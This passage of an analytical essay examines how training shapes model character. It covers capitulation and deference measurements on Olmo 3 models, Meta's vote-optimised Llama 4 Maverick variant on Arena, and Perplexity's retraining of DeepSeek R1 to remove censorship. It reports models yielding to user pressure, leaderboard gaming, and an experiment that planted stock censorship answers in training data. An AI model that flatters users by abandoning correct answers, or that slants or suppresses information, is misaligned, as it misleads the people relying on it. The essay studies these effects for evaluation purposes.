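The opposing opinion raises the probability of a flip from 0.20 to 0.80 when "wrong" is planted, and from 0.30 to 0.90 when "acceptable" is planted. Both increases are 0.60, so capitulation is 0.60. The same formula applies to bare challenges.

Deference measures how far the second verdict follows the user's stated side, whether or not the user agrees with the planted verdict. Write $P(r,u)$ for the probability of "wrong" when the planted verdict is $r$ and the user states $u$, with $W$ for wrong and $A$ for acceptable:

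$$\delta = \frac{1}{4}\big[P(W,W) + P(A,W) - P(W,A) - P(A,A)\big]$$

Here $\delta$ is (0.95 + 0.90 − 0.20 − 0.05)/4, or 0.40. Its maximum is 0.5, because it is half the average change in probability when the user switches sides. The Olmo 3 7B base scored 0.54 for capitulation and 0.42 for deference. The deference score means that switching the user's opinion moved the model's second verdict by 84 percentage points on average.

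### Comparing models question by question

Two models can have the same average capitulation but yield on different accounts. Huang and Cai therefore also record an item map, a list of 240 numbers, one for the effect of pressure on each account. They calculate these effects in log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, instead of percentage points. For the invented account, the opposing opinion adds 2.8 to the log-odds of a flip when "wrong" is planted and 3.0 when "acceptable" is, so its entry is the average, about 2.9. The real entries also average over two wordings of the opinion and both orders of the answer options.

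The maps of two models may look alike simply because both models waver on the same accounts even without pressure. To remove that overlap, the researchers first try to predict the finished model's map from an earlier checkpoint's unpressured answers alone. These are its answers after the neutral remark and after no remark, for both planted verdicts and both option orders. That makes eight probabilities per account, each entered as a probability and as log-odds. They then add the checkpoint's own map to the prediction and see how much the error shrinks:

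$$I = 1 - \frac{\text{SSE}(\text{unpressured answers} + \text{map})}{\text{SSE}(\text{unpressured answers})}$$

SSE is the sum of squared prediction errors. The researchers fit the prediction on four fifths of the accounts, measure its errors on the remaining fifth, and repeat until they have held out every account once. The result, $I$, is a held-out partial $R^2$. If predicting from the unpressured answers alone gives an error of 200 and adding the checkpoint's map cuts it to 20, $I$ is 0.90. If the error falls only to 180, $I$ is 0.10, and the map barely helps predict where the finished model will yield.

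### How much Instruct and Think yield

Instruct and Think inherited most of their tendency to yield from the base model, where it had appeared during mid-training. On the moral accounts, post-training made Instruct yield less than the base and Think yield more, by roughly 0.15 or less in each case.

Instruct's lower capitulation figure doesn't necessarily mean that it holds its ground better, because capitulation counts only the flips beyond those that follow a neutral remark. The figure therefore also falls when a model drops its verdict for no reason. Judging from Huang and Cai's measure of commitment, Instruct abandoned the planted verdict about 64% of the time when the user only asked for the final answer again, and Think about 27%. Deference to a stated opinion differed much less, at 0.37 for Instruct and 0.41 for Think, so the two models differ more in how they treat a verdict they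 have supposedly just given.

The direction of the change also depends on the questions. Huang and Cai repeated the test on 240 factual claims with true or false verdicts. Capitulation to an opposing opinion was 0.39 for the base model, 0.50 for Instruct and 0.68 for Think. At 32 billion parameters, however, both post-trained models capitulated slightly less than their base on the same claims. The 7B Instruct model deferred only slightly more when the planted verdict was correct (0.42) than when it was incorrect (0.38), and Think's deference was almost equal in the two cases.

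Think's results need a large qualification because the researchers measured its verdicts without its main trained habit, reasoning before it answers. It might yield to pressure more or less if it reasoned first. When the researchers sampled whole replies from Think, they also put an empty reasoning block in front. Across the factual claims, the effect of pressure in sampled replies correlated with the effect measured from word probabilities at 0.92 for Instruct but only 0.52 for Think.

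### Which questions they yield on

The two siblings differ much more clearly in their item maps than in their averages. The table shows how well other versions predict each finished 7B model's map for opposing opinions on the moral accounts.

| Source of the prediction | Instruct's map | Think's map |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Own SFT checkpoint | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| Own DPO checkpoint | 0.92 | 0.93 |
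| The other finished model | 0.11 | 0.14 |

A DPO checkpoint is the finished model before its RL stage, so a DPO value above 0.9 mainly means that RL hardly changed the pattern. The SFT row is more informative because it shows that Think's map was nearly complete after SFT, while Instruct's changed substantially during DPO.

Think and Instruct differ even though both descend from Think's SFT checkpoint. When Huang and Cai pooled all 13 lines of pressure, this checkpoint predicted 0.89 of the finished Think model's map. No checkpoint on the Think route predicted more than 0.23 of Instruct's map, at either model size. Evidently, Instruct's own SFT and DPO replaced most of the pattern it started with, so the shared first stage did not fix where the two models yield.

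The gap between a model's own route and its sibling's appears in more than one test format, but its size varies. At 7B, it is about as large with Olmo's chat template as with plain "User" and "Assistant" labels. On the factual claims, the finished siblings predict each other's maps better, at about 0.44, but still far less well than their own DPO checkpoints do. With the 32B models and the chat template, Instruct predicts 0.45 of Think's map on the moral accounts.

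For example, in one account, about someone with headaches from headbutting a teacher over a paper, an opposing opinion raised the probability of a flip by 0.80 in one model trained from the Olmo 3 7B base and by 0.18 in another. Huang and Cai chose this example for its large difference, so it isn't typical. Even so, a safety tester who knew only one model's weak points would often look in the wrong place when testing the other. Huang and Cai found the same general pattern among Tülu 3, Hermes 3 and Meta's Instruct, which share a Llama base.

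A base model's internal activity could also contain information about its descendants' weak points that doesn't show in its answers. To check this, the researchers added a simple linear readout of that activity to the prediction. This raised the score by 0.07 for the two 7B models and by 0.17 to 0.18 for the 32B models. The readout helps somewhat, but a model's own later checkpoints are still far better predictors.

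The study can't separate the effect of the recipe from chance, because each route has only one training run and the error margins cover only the choice of questions. Nobody knows how well a second Instruct, trained on the same data with a new random seed, would predict the first one's map. A score of 0.9 would make the low sibling scores strong evidence that the recipes determine where a model yields, but if it were 0.3, much of the pattern could be an accident of training.

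### The RL-Zero models stay closer to the base

With plain role labels, the base predicted between 0.33 and 0.94 of the pooled maps of the five RL-Zero models, which were trained with RL alone, but only 0.09 for Instruct and 0.04 for Think.

| RL-Zero model | Predicted by the base, plain labels | Predicted by the base, chat template |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Code | 0.91 | 0.58 |
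| General chat | 0.81 | 0.20 |
| Mixture | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Instruction following | 0.33 | 0.05 |

Training on mathematics or code mostly preserved the base's pattern of yielding. This fits the suggestion that the habits R1-Zero's training didn't reward were close to those of its base, although no one has run this test on R1-Zero.

The instruction-following model moved furthest from the base. Its reward was 1 if an answer met every constraint in the user's prompt and 0 otherwise, and such training plausibly also changes how a model responds to a user's opinion. The mixture model gives some support for this because its training included the same kind of task. Its map predicts 0.70 of the instruction-following model's map, about twice as much as the base's map does. Random drift from the base would not be expected to make these two models more like each other than like the base.

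Using the chat template weakens the result considerably. The order of the five models is the same, but only the mathematics and code models remain clearly tied to the base. This is possibly because neither the base nor the RL-Zero models were trained much on this format, so their answers may be erratic. But people normally use a chat model through the template, so the plain-label figures are a poor guide to behaviour in a real conversation.

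We also can't yet conclude that RL changes character less than SFT or DPO does. The Instruct and Think routes used millions of SFT examples, many of them conversations written by other assistants. The RL-Zero runs used much less data and didn't train the model to imitate text from other models. A fair test would match the amount of training and the subject matter.

### Emotion judgements along the same route

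*Too Categorical to be Human* (2026), a study of how models judge emotions, places the main change earlier, in mid-training. It uses 270 everyday scenarios, each written to fit one of 15 emotions. The study prompts the model to imagine being in the situation and feeling, say, guilt. The model then rates the situation from 1 to 11 on 17 questions, such as how pleasant it was and how much effort it took. For comparison, 72 people in the United States rated the same scenarios.

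The ratings place each scenario at a point in a 17-dimensional space, where the scenarios for one emotion form a cloud. The researchers divide the average distance between the clouds of different emotions by the average distance between random halves of the same cloud. A high ratio means that the emotions are sharply separated and that all instances of an emotion, such as guilt, look alike. The human ratio was about 1.31. Eight finished models from several companies scored between 1.47 and 2.01, even when the prompt didn't name the emotion as it had for the people.

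The researchers then followed Olmo 3 7B through six checkpoints. At every stage, the model varied less within an emotion than people did. After pretraining, its emotions were also less separated from each other than people's. That separation changed most after mid-training, which included a lot of reasoning text. The later alignment stages had little effect on the separation between emotions or the variation within them, but post-training did concentrate the model's probability on fewer points of the rating scale.

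Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, describes a similar gap between what a model encodes and how it answers. Laubrock asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity could tell the texts apart well, but the models answered poorly, and post-training made their answers worse on average. Laubrock also asked the models whether negated statements were true or false. On this task, post-training improved the answers of several bases whose internal activity already distinguished true statements from false ones almost perfectly.

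The emotion results are consistent with the item maps because the separation ratio summarises all 15 emotions in one number, much as capitulation summarises 240 accounts. For Olmo 3, both numbers changed markedly during mid-training. Instruct and Think could have nearly equal ratios and still disagree about which situations call for guilt and which for shame. Comparing their ratings scenario by scenario, as Huang and Cai did for yielding, would show whether they do.

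## The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025. Anyone can download the model, which has about 402 billion weights and uses 17 billion of them for each token. Meta's launch post gave it a score of 1417 on the Arena website, then called Chatbot Arena or LMArena. That put Maverick in second place, slightly below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and above GPT-4o, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. But the score belonged to an "experimental chat version", a different model from the one people could download. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that users quickly noticed the download lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers they had seen on the site.

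In a statement on 8 April, which the programmer Willison (2025) reproduced, Arena said Meta should have made clearer that the tested version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena published more than 2,000 of that version's head-to-head contests, with prompts, answers and votes, and promised to change its rules. It also added the downloadable version to the site, where it ranked 32nd by 12 April, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), which adds that score differences between models are often marginal.

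The episode is useful for studying character because the two models reportedly share a base, one was tuned to win votes, and there is a public record of that model's answers.

### From votes to scores

To turn its visitors' votes into a ranking, Arena gives every model a score and adjusts all the scores together until they predict the votes as well as possible. This is the Bradley–Terry model, and on Arena's scale, borrowed from chess, it predicts

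$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(s_A - s_B)/400}}$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the two scores and ties don't count. Take a model with 1417 points and another with 1273, which is 144 fewer. Since $10^{-0.36}$ is about 0.44, the first should win 1/1.44 of their contests, or about 70%. The weaker model would still win three votes in ten. A gap of 11 points, which will matter below, corresponds to a win rate of only 51.6%.

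The method can compare two models that were never matched directly by using their results against common opponents. A score depends on who votes and what they ask, and it doesn't show why voters preferred an answer.

### How the answers differed

The Decoder describes the experimental version's answers in the published contests as longer and more formatted, "with frequent emoticon use". Those contests matched it against other models, so they don't compare the two Mavericks directly. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Feedback Forensics*. They gave the released Maverick the same prompts and paired its answers with the experimental version's. For each of 40 traits, a judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, picked the answer that showed more of the trait or declined to choose.

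Their measure, called strength, multiplies the share of pairs in which the judge chose a side by a chance-corrected rate of agreement. This works out to a simple difference:

strength = share of pairs where the judge picked the experimental version − share where it picked the released one

If the judge picked the experimental version in 80 of 100 pairs, the released one in 10 and neither in 10, the strength would be 0.70. The researchers also applied the measure to 10,000 Arena votes from the summer of 2024, putting the answer voters chose in place of the experimental version's. A positive number in the table's last column means that winning answers tended to show more of the trait than losing ones.

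| Trait | Experimental vs released Maverick | Winning vs losing answers, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.97 | 0.16 |
| More bold and italics | 0.96 | 0.08 |
| More enthusiastic tone | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| Engages more actively with the user | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| More personal pronouns | 0.94 | −0.01 |
| Follows the requested format more strictly | −0.14 | 0.07 |
| More formal language | −0.37 | 0.03 |
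| More concise | −0.75 | −0.09 |

The two versions differ greatly for models with the same name. The judge rated the experimental version wordier in at least 97% of pairs. The top five rows are not independent findings, though, because a longer answer has more room for bold text, pronouns and exclamations.

The two columns match on length and formatting but not on much else. Voters in 2024 barely rewarded enthusiasm and didn't reward personal pronouns. They slightly favoured formal language and following the requested format, and the experimental Maverick showed less of both. So the model was not simply an exaggerated version of what those voters liked. Tastes may have changed by 2025, or training for one trait may have produced others. Meta may also have had its own ideas about how a lively assistant sounds.

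Arena's own analysis, published in April 2025, found a larger role for tone. A judge model sorted answers into five tones. Arena reports that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except negative. Very negative answers did surprisingly well, probably because some visitors ask the model to insult them.

*Feedback Forensics* compares the judge's labels with those of two of its researchers, who labelled 101 pairs for ten traits. When the researchers and the judge both chose a side, they agreed 88% of the time on average, and 95% on verbosity. But in a comparison of other assistants, replacing Gemini with a Claude model as judge moved one model's strength for politeness by 0.69. The values near 1 in the table would probably hold up with a different judge, but the −0.14 for following formats might not.

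### Style control

Arena already had a way to adjust for length and formatting. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, add features of style to the regression that produces the scores. With length as the only feature, the model becomes

$$\log\frac{P(A \text{ wins})}{P(B \text{ wins})} = \beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma z, \qquad z = \frac{\text{length}_A - \text{length}_B}{\text{length}_A + \text{length}_B}$$

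Here $\beta$ is a model's strength once length is accounted for, and $\gamma$ is the effect of length on voters in general. Dividing by the combined length makes $z$ a relative difference, so a 20-token gap gives 0.33 between answers of 40 and 20 tokens but only 0.02 between answers of 520 and 500.

Suppose two models are equally strong, but one writes 300 tokens where the other writes 100, and $\gamma$ is 0.8 (an invented value). Then $z$ is 0.5, the log-odds are 0.4, and the wordier model wins 60% of the votes. The ordinary ranking would put it about 70 points ahead. Style control would attribute the whole lead to length and score the two models equally.

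The real version also counts headers, bold text and lists, but Li and colleagues found that length mattered most. When they first applied the method in 2024, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

With style control on, the experimental Maverick dropped from second place to fifth, and its score from 1417 to 1307. The two scores come from different regressions, so the difference doesn't measure how many points its style was worth. Arena later added emojis and tone to the style features it controls for. The experimental Maverick again ranked lower than it did without style control, as did xAI's Grok-3, while Claude 3.7 ranked higher.

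Fifth place was still far above the released version's 32nd. The experimental version may also have given better answers, but style control can't establish this. The correction can remove too much, because length sometimes comes with quality. Li and colleagues give the example of a step-by-step explanation, which may make an answer both longer and better. The correction can also remove too little, because the list of features doesn't include everything that might sway voters, such as flattery. And $\gamma$ is an average over all the models on the site, so it may fit poorly for one whose style is so extreme.

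### Meta's account and its critics

Meta told The Verge, according to heise online, that it experiments with all kinds of versions and that this one was optimized for chat. Heise online also notes that Arena did not specifically forbid customized models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. Arena complained that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers". The technology writer Malik (2025), in *Meta Fudging Facts Again. This time about AI*, called the episode classic Facebook "smoke and mirrors".

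Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a separate accusation that Meta had trained Llama 4 on test questions. He attributed the uneven quality users reported to services that had not finished setting up the model. Faulty setup could explain some of the released version's bad answers, but it is unlikely to explain why the other version wrote the longer answer in nearly every pair.

### Choosing among private variants

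Other models related to Maverick were also on the site. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 anonymous Meta models there in March 2025, just before the release, or 43 including those on Arena's separate ranking for images. Arena let developers test such variants privately and did not publish scores for the ones that were never released. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the same site.

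Publishing only the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose $N$ variants have the same true score $\mu$, and the limited number of votes adds a random error with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the highest observed score is on average

$$E[\max] = \mu + c_N\,\sigma$$

where $c_N$ is 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten, about 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. The developer would publish a number above $\mu$ although no variant is better than $\mu$.

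Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by submitting the same Cohere model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The error margins were about 20 points either way, so the difference is ordinary noise, but a developer who can discard the lower score can exploit it. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them, although their error margins also overlap.

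How much developers gain in practice is disputed. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports its own simulation inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. In its reply, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena objects that such figures depend on how much variation the researchers chose to put in, and that the simulation doesn't separate lucky scores from real differences between variants, which a benchmark is meant to detect. Arena puts the gain from luck at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and says it disappears as new votes arrive.

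Arena has the better argument about luck. By the formula above, a gain of 11 points from 50 variants implies a $\sigma$ of about 5, so the gain from 27 variants would be about 10 points. That is unlikely to explain the difference between second place and 32nd.

Real differences between variants matter more for character. If 27 candidates differ in tone and length, and a developer keeps the one voters like best, that choice moves the model's manner towards the voters' taste without further training. It is unknown whether Meta chose the experimental Maverick this way, because Singh and colleagues could not see the private variants' scores.

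Arena has since closed the loophole that Meta used. Its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated 30 April 2026, limits the ranking to publicly available models. A developer can get a score shortly before release, but must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ. Scores based on pre-release votes stay marked as preliminary until enough new votes come in. A later version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these rules, and both versions still let developers test several variants privately. So a company can still tune a model for votes, as long as it releases that model.

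### What the two versions share

The evidence that the two Mavericks share a base is thin. Al-Dahle's announcement attributes the 1417 score to "an experimental chat version" of Maverick, and the model's full name was Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental. Meta never released that version's weights, so nobody outside the company can compare them with those of the downloadable model. A shared base is plausible, because pretraining a second model of this size just for a leaderboard would make little sense. But the two versions could have started from different checkpoints of the same pretraining run.

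Meta hasn't disclosed how it trained the experimental version either. It may have used different SFT examples, preference rewards like those in the last stage of DeepSeek's R1, or more of the same training. Some of the difference may also come from a system prompt, a hidden instruction placed before the conversation, rather than from the weights. Arena's April 2026 rules let a developer choose a system prompt for a public model. If the experimental Maverick had one in 2025 that asked for detailed, cheerful answers, the prompt could explain part of the model's manner. The case shows how much a model's manner can change when its developer aims for votes, but not which training step, if any, caused the change.

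Singh and colleagues ran a smaller experiment in which both the base and the change are known. They trained three models from one 7-billion-parameter Cohere base for the same number of steps, with 0%, 30% or 70% of the SFT examples taken from Arena contests. They then used GPT-4o to compare each model's answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 500 difficult Arena prompts.

| Share of Arena data | Win rate on Arena prompts (%) | MMLU, a knowledge test (%) |
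|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5 | 66.5 |
| 30% | 42.7 | 64.4 |
| 70% | 49.9 | 65.9 |

The win rate more than doubled while the knowledge score fell slightly. Arena objects that no people voted in this test, so it can't show what would happen on the site. The researchers didn't measure tone or length, and 7.3% of Arena prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. Some of the gain may therefore come from practice on the kinds of question Arena's visitors ask rather than from a more pleasing manner.

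## Perplexity's R1 1776

In February 2025, Perplexity, an American AI search company, retrained DeepSeek's R1 and called the result R1 1776, after the year of the Declaration of Independence. Perplexity described the training in outline, and anyone can download both models, so the change is fairly well documented, unlike Meta's work on the experimental Maverick.

R1 1776 is therefore a later modification of R1, not its sibling. Perplexity set out to change how R1 handles political subjects that the Chinese government censors. Comparing the two models can't separate the base model's contribution from that of DeepSeek's post-training, but it can show whether a developer can change one part of a finished character without changing the rest.

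Perplexity said in a blog post quoted by eWeek that it could not use R1's reasoning "without first mitigating its bias and censorship", so it post-trained the model. Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* gives the example of someone asking what would happen to Nvidia's share price if China invaded Taiwan.

### How R1 answers questions about Chinese politics

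*R1dacted* sorts R1's censored answers into stock official answers and refusals, both of which leave out R1's usual chain of reasoning. When asked about the historical background of Taiwan's independence movement, R1 replied that Taiwan had been part of China since ancient times and that reunification would surely come. When asked about the significance of Tiananmen Square, it replied that it could not answer.

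The researchers collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 either refused or met with a stock answer. They started from 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet and that China Digital Times, an independent news organisation, had archived, and used them to define 96 categories of sensitive topics. They took questions on these topics from Reddit and Twitter, had GPT-4o write more, and dropped any prompt that one of three American models flagged as harmful. They then ran the rest through R1 and kept only the prompts it censored. R1 gave a stock answer to 97.3% of these and refused 2.7%, so a test that counted only refusals would have missed nearly all of the censorship.

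The habit seems to depend on being asked a direct question, since R1 summarised and translated sensitive articles without showing it. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a subtler form, in which R1 mentions sensitive content in its reasoning but omits it from the answer. On nearly all of the 99 topics examined, the reasoning contained more of the relevant keywords than the answer did. But reasoning is usually longer than the answer, so some of that gap would appear on any subject.

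Results also vary with the company that hosts the model. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared R1 with a group of mostly Western models on 100 questions about China. R1's answers diverged from theirs in all ten categories, but answers from the copy on Amazon's cloud service did not. On 100 questions about American politics, neither version stood out.

### Prompts chosen from one model's failures

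V3 gave a stock official answer to 12.92% of the 10,030 prompts and refused 0.48%. That makes 13.4% in all, against 100% for R1. These figures overstate the difference between the two models, because R1's own answers decided which prompts went into the set. Write $R$ for the event that R1 censors a candidate prompt and $V$ for the event that V3 does. On the filtered set, the two rates are

$$\text{R1: } \frac{P(R)}{P(R)} = 1, \qquad \text{V3: } \frac{P(R \cap V)}{P(R)}$$

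A prompt that V3 censors and R1 answers never enters the set, so it can't count against V3.

Suppose two models each censor 60 of 100 candidate questions, and both censor 45 of the same ones. A researcher who keeps only the 60 that the first model censored will report censorship rates of 100% for the first model and 75% for the second. Keeping the second model's 60 instead would reverse the result, although the models are equally restrictive. Even R1 would probably score below 100% on a second run, because it samples its answers and some prompts will have entered the test set by chance.

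The size of the distortion depends on how many candidates the filter removed. The researchers also had GPT-4.1 write a balanced set of 2,880 questions, 30 for each category, and kept them all regardless of how R1 answered. R1 censored every question in 66 of the 96 categories and more than 90% in another 20, which implies about 94% or more overall. If R1 censored the candidates for the main set at the same rate, the filter removed few of them, and V3's rate before filtering was at most about 19%. But nine tenths of the main set came from Reddit and Twitter, where people mention China in many contexts, so the filter may have removed far more of those posts. The researchers tested only R1 on the balanced set, and running V3 on it would help resolve this uncertainty.

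Two other tests chose questions by topic. One is Perplexity's own evaluation, described below. The non-profit SpeechMap ran the other. It asked several models 50 questions on sensitive Chinese subjects in Chinese, English and Finnish, and used an AI model to classify each response as complete, evasive or a refusal. The China Media Project (2025), a research group that studies Chinese media, published the results for the questions asked in Chinese.

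| Test | Prompts | R1 censored or evaded (%) | V3 censored or evaded (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *R1dacted* | Kept because R1 censored them | 100 | 13.4 |
| Perplexity | Frequently censored topics | about 85 | about 73 |
| SpeechMap, in Chinese | Sensitive Chinese subjects | 70 | 48 |

The gap shrinks from 87 points to 12 in Perplexity's test and 22 in SpeechMap's. Selection is probably not the only reason, because Perplexity and SpeechMap also counted evasive answers, and V3 may often evade a question without reciting a slogan. SpeechMap's gap is only 11 questions out of 50. Still, R1 is more restricted than V3 in all three tests, so its post-training very likely strengthened the habit.

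The filter also distorts comparisons between languages. When the researchers translated the prompts, R1 censored 99.57% of them in Chinese, 81.34% in Korean and 61.16% in Farsi. The filter guarantees an English figure of 100%, so these numbers aren't evidence that R1 is stricter in English than in Chinese.

A fair comparison of V3 and R1 would use questions written by topic, by someone who hadn't yet seen either model's answers. Both models would get each question several times, in the same languages and through the same kind of host. The judge would see only the final answers, since a missing chain of reasoning would otherwise mark an answer as R1's.

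### What Perplexity did to R1

According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, human experts listed about 300 topics that China censors. Perplexity built a multilingual classifier for those topics and used it to select 40,000 prompts, excluding any with personal information. For each prompt, it produced a factual answer preceded by a chain of reasoning in R1's usual style. It then used ordinary SFT to train R1 to imitate these examples.

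The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* describes the prompts differently, as ones that had already triggered censored replies. It adds that Perplexity found it hard to obtain accurate, well-reasoned answers and has not disclosed exactly where the answers came from. Their source matters for judging the model's character because, if another company's model wrote them, R1 1776 learned that model's way of discussing China as well as the willingness to discuss it.

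Perplexity evaluated the models on more than 1,000 examples in several languages. Human annotators and model judges decided whether each answer was evasive or overly sanitised, but Perplexity doesn't specify how it combined the two. R1 1776 and GPT-4o both scored 0% for censorship, o3-mini about 1% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 5%, all far below R1 and V3. Perplexity chose both the training topics and the test, so the result shows that the training worked on the kind of question it targeted.

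R1 and R1 1776 scored within a few tenths of a point of each other on MMLU, DROP and MATH-500, which test knowledge, reading and mathematics. On AIME 2024, the DeepLearning.AI article gives 80.96% for R1 and 79.8% for R1 1776. It may have swapped the two scores, because DeepSeek published 79.8% for R1. Either way, the difference is about a third of one question on a 30-question exam.

*R1dacted* independently tested R1 1776 by sending it all 10,030 prompts through Perplexity's service, and found no stock answers or refusals. Because the prompt set was built from R1's failures, it is well suited to checking whether those failures were gone, but it can't reveal new refusals on subjects that R1 discussed freely.

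### Chinese answers and compressed weights

All of those prompts were in English. In March 2025 the China Media Project tried the free version of R1 1776 in both English and Chinese. The model handled most contentious subjects with more nuance in English, but its Chinese answers had hardly changed. In Chinese, it still wrote that Taiwan "has been an inalienable part of China since ancient times", and it praised the government's record in Xinjiang. The group didn't report how many questions it asked, so this is more an observation than a measurement, but it conflicts with Perplexity's perfect score on a multilingual test.

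A technical fault could account for part of the conflict. Companies often quantize a model before they serve it, storing each weight less precisely to save memory and computing. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025), Rager, Wendler and colleagues studied a smaller R1 1776 with 70 billion parameters, which descends from Meta's Llama through a DeepSeek model distilled from R1. At full precision it refused none of ten groups of topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, but with 8-bit weights it refused all ten. A Perplexity engineer confirmed to them that the company's live service had been running a quantized version, and Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

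The China Media Project ran its test before the fix. *R1dacted* probably tested the model after it, since one of its judges, GPT-4.1, was released later that month. But quantization doesn't neatly explain a difference between languages, because Rager and colleagues found that the 8-bit model was censored in both English and Chinese.

The quantization result suggests that the retraining masked the model's censorship without removing it. The retraining may have changed many weights by less than the gap between adjacent 8-bit values, so that rounding undid much of the change. Nobody has shown this for the full-sized model, and the two studies disagree about the smaller model's parent, DeepSeek's distilled 70B model. Rager and colleagues found heavy political censorship in it, while *R1dacted* found censorship on only 0.15% of the prompts that R1 censored.

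Pretraining may also explain the Chinese answers. Fortune (2026) reports a study in *Nature* which found that Chinese state media gets into training data and can influence what models write about China. GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English, although neither company had reason to train them that way. Some of R1's slant in Chinese may therefore come from its base model's training text, and teaching R1 to stop refusing would not remove that part. The China Media Project similarly distinguishes withholding information from what the Party calls public opinion guidance, which works through framing and the choice of sources. The group also reports that R1-Zero, which had no SFT, seems to have few political restrictions, but it gives no figures.

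Post-training can affect a model's Chinese and English answers differently. When DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025, the share of SpeechMap's questions that got a complete answer in Chinese fell from 30% to 2%, or a single question. The new version was slightly more open than the old one in English. Perplexity has not published how many of its 40,000 examples were in Chinese, so too few Chinese examples could also explain the unchanged answers.

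### Did the change stay narrow?

The steady mathematics scores show that Perplexity didn't damage R1's reasoning, but they don't measure its other habits. Rager and colleagues provide a little evidence on refusals. The 8-bit version of the smaller R1 1776 still refused requests about weapons, self-harm and fraud, like the other models they tested. But it complied on some subjects that DeepSeek's distilled model refused, including drugs and workplace problems. The retraining might have loosened these refusals as a side effect, but the two models could also differ for reasons unrelated to politics.

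A small experiment in *R1dacted* shows how easily the effects of this kind of training spread. The researchers added stock answers about Taiwan to 1,000 reasoning examples and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small Alibaba assistant, on the mixture. With 30 stock answers, the model censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. It also censored more on other Chinese subjects that the added examples had not covered, and it skipped its reasoning more often on science questions. Its scores on mathematics and science tests changed little. The result doesn't carry over directly to Perplexity's training, which used more than a thousand times as many examples on a much larger model, and aimed to remove censorship rather than add it. But it shows that a model's answers to unrelated questions can change while its test scores stay stable.

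R1's political slant extended beyond topics censored in China. In *A Cross-Cultural Comparison of LLM-based Public Opinion Simulation* (2025), researchers asked R1 to answer survey questions as people with particular backgrounds would. When asked about the value of a work of art, it skipped its reasoning and praised the Communist Party's support for the arts. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also found such slants in cultural and lifestyle content. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* reports that a DeepSeek model switched to official Chinese messaging in about a quarter of its answers on sensitive subjects in other countries, such as human rights and the treatment of minorities. An evaluation built around Chinese topics could miss any of this slant that remains in R1 1776.

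### The claim to be unbiased

Perplexity's *R1 1776*, the page that accompanies the download, promises "unbiased, accurate, and factual information". The company's published test measured evasion, so it doesn't show that the model is unbiased. A model that answered every question about China with a one-sided attack on the government would also have scored 0% for censorship.

Outside evidence on R1 1776's accuracy is unfavourable. *R1dacted* took 600 of its prompts and compared R1 1776's answers with uncensored answers obtained from R1 itself. GPT-4.1 judged R1's answer more factual in 58.17% of cases, and o3 did so in 62.5%. With 600 prompts, margins of that size are unlikely to be due to chance, although both judges are OpenAI models and might share a preference for R1's style. R1 evidently contained a good deal of information about the subjects it avoided, and retraining did not make the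 answers on those subjects more accurate.

One of R1 1776's errors hints at a bias toward the best-known episodes of Chinese dissent. The model described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a manifesto calling for constitutional democracy. GPT-4.1 marked both statements as false, on the grounds that Qin's activism began in the late 1970s and that he signed the charter but did not write it. Training on thousands of answers about repression might well make a model more likely to bring up those episodes where they don't belong, but the researchers chose this example to illustrate an error, and nobody has counted how often R1 1776 makes errors of this kind.

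The researchers also had GPT-4.1 judge whether R1's uncensored answers or R1 1776's answers were closer to those of o3-mini-high, which they treated as relatively unbiased on China. GPT-4.1 chose R1's answers 69.83% of the time, which the researchers take as a sign that R1 1776 may still be biased. This is weak evidence, because an answer can differ from o3-mini-high's in length or emphasis without being slanted. Also, if American models' answers about China depend on the language of the question, as *Fortune* reports, none of them is a neutral reference.

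Critics have accused the model of the opposite bias from R1's. A user called c0rnP1ex alleged an "anti-China propaganda framework" in *Report*, a post on the model's download page, but offered no test results.

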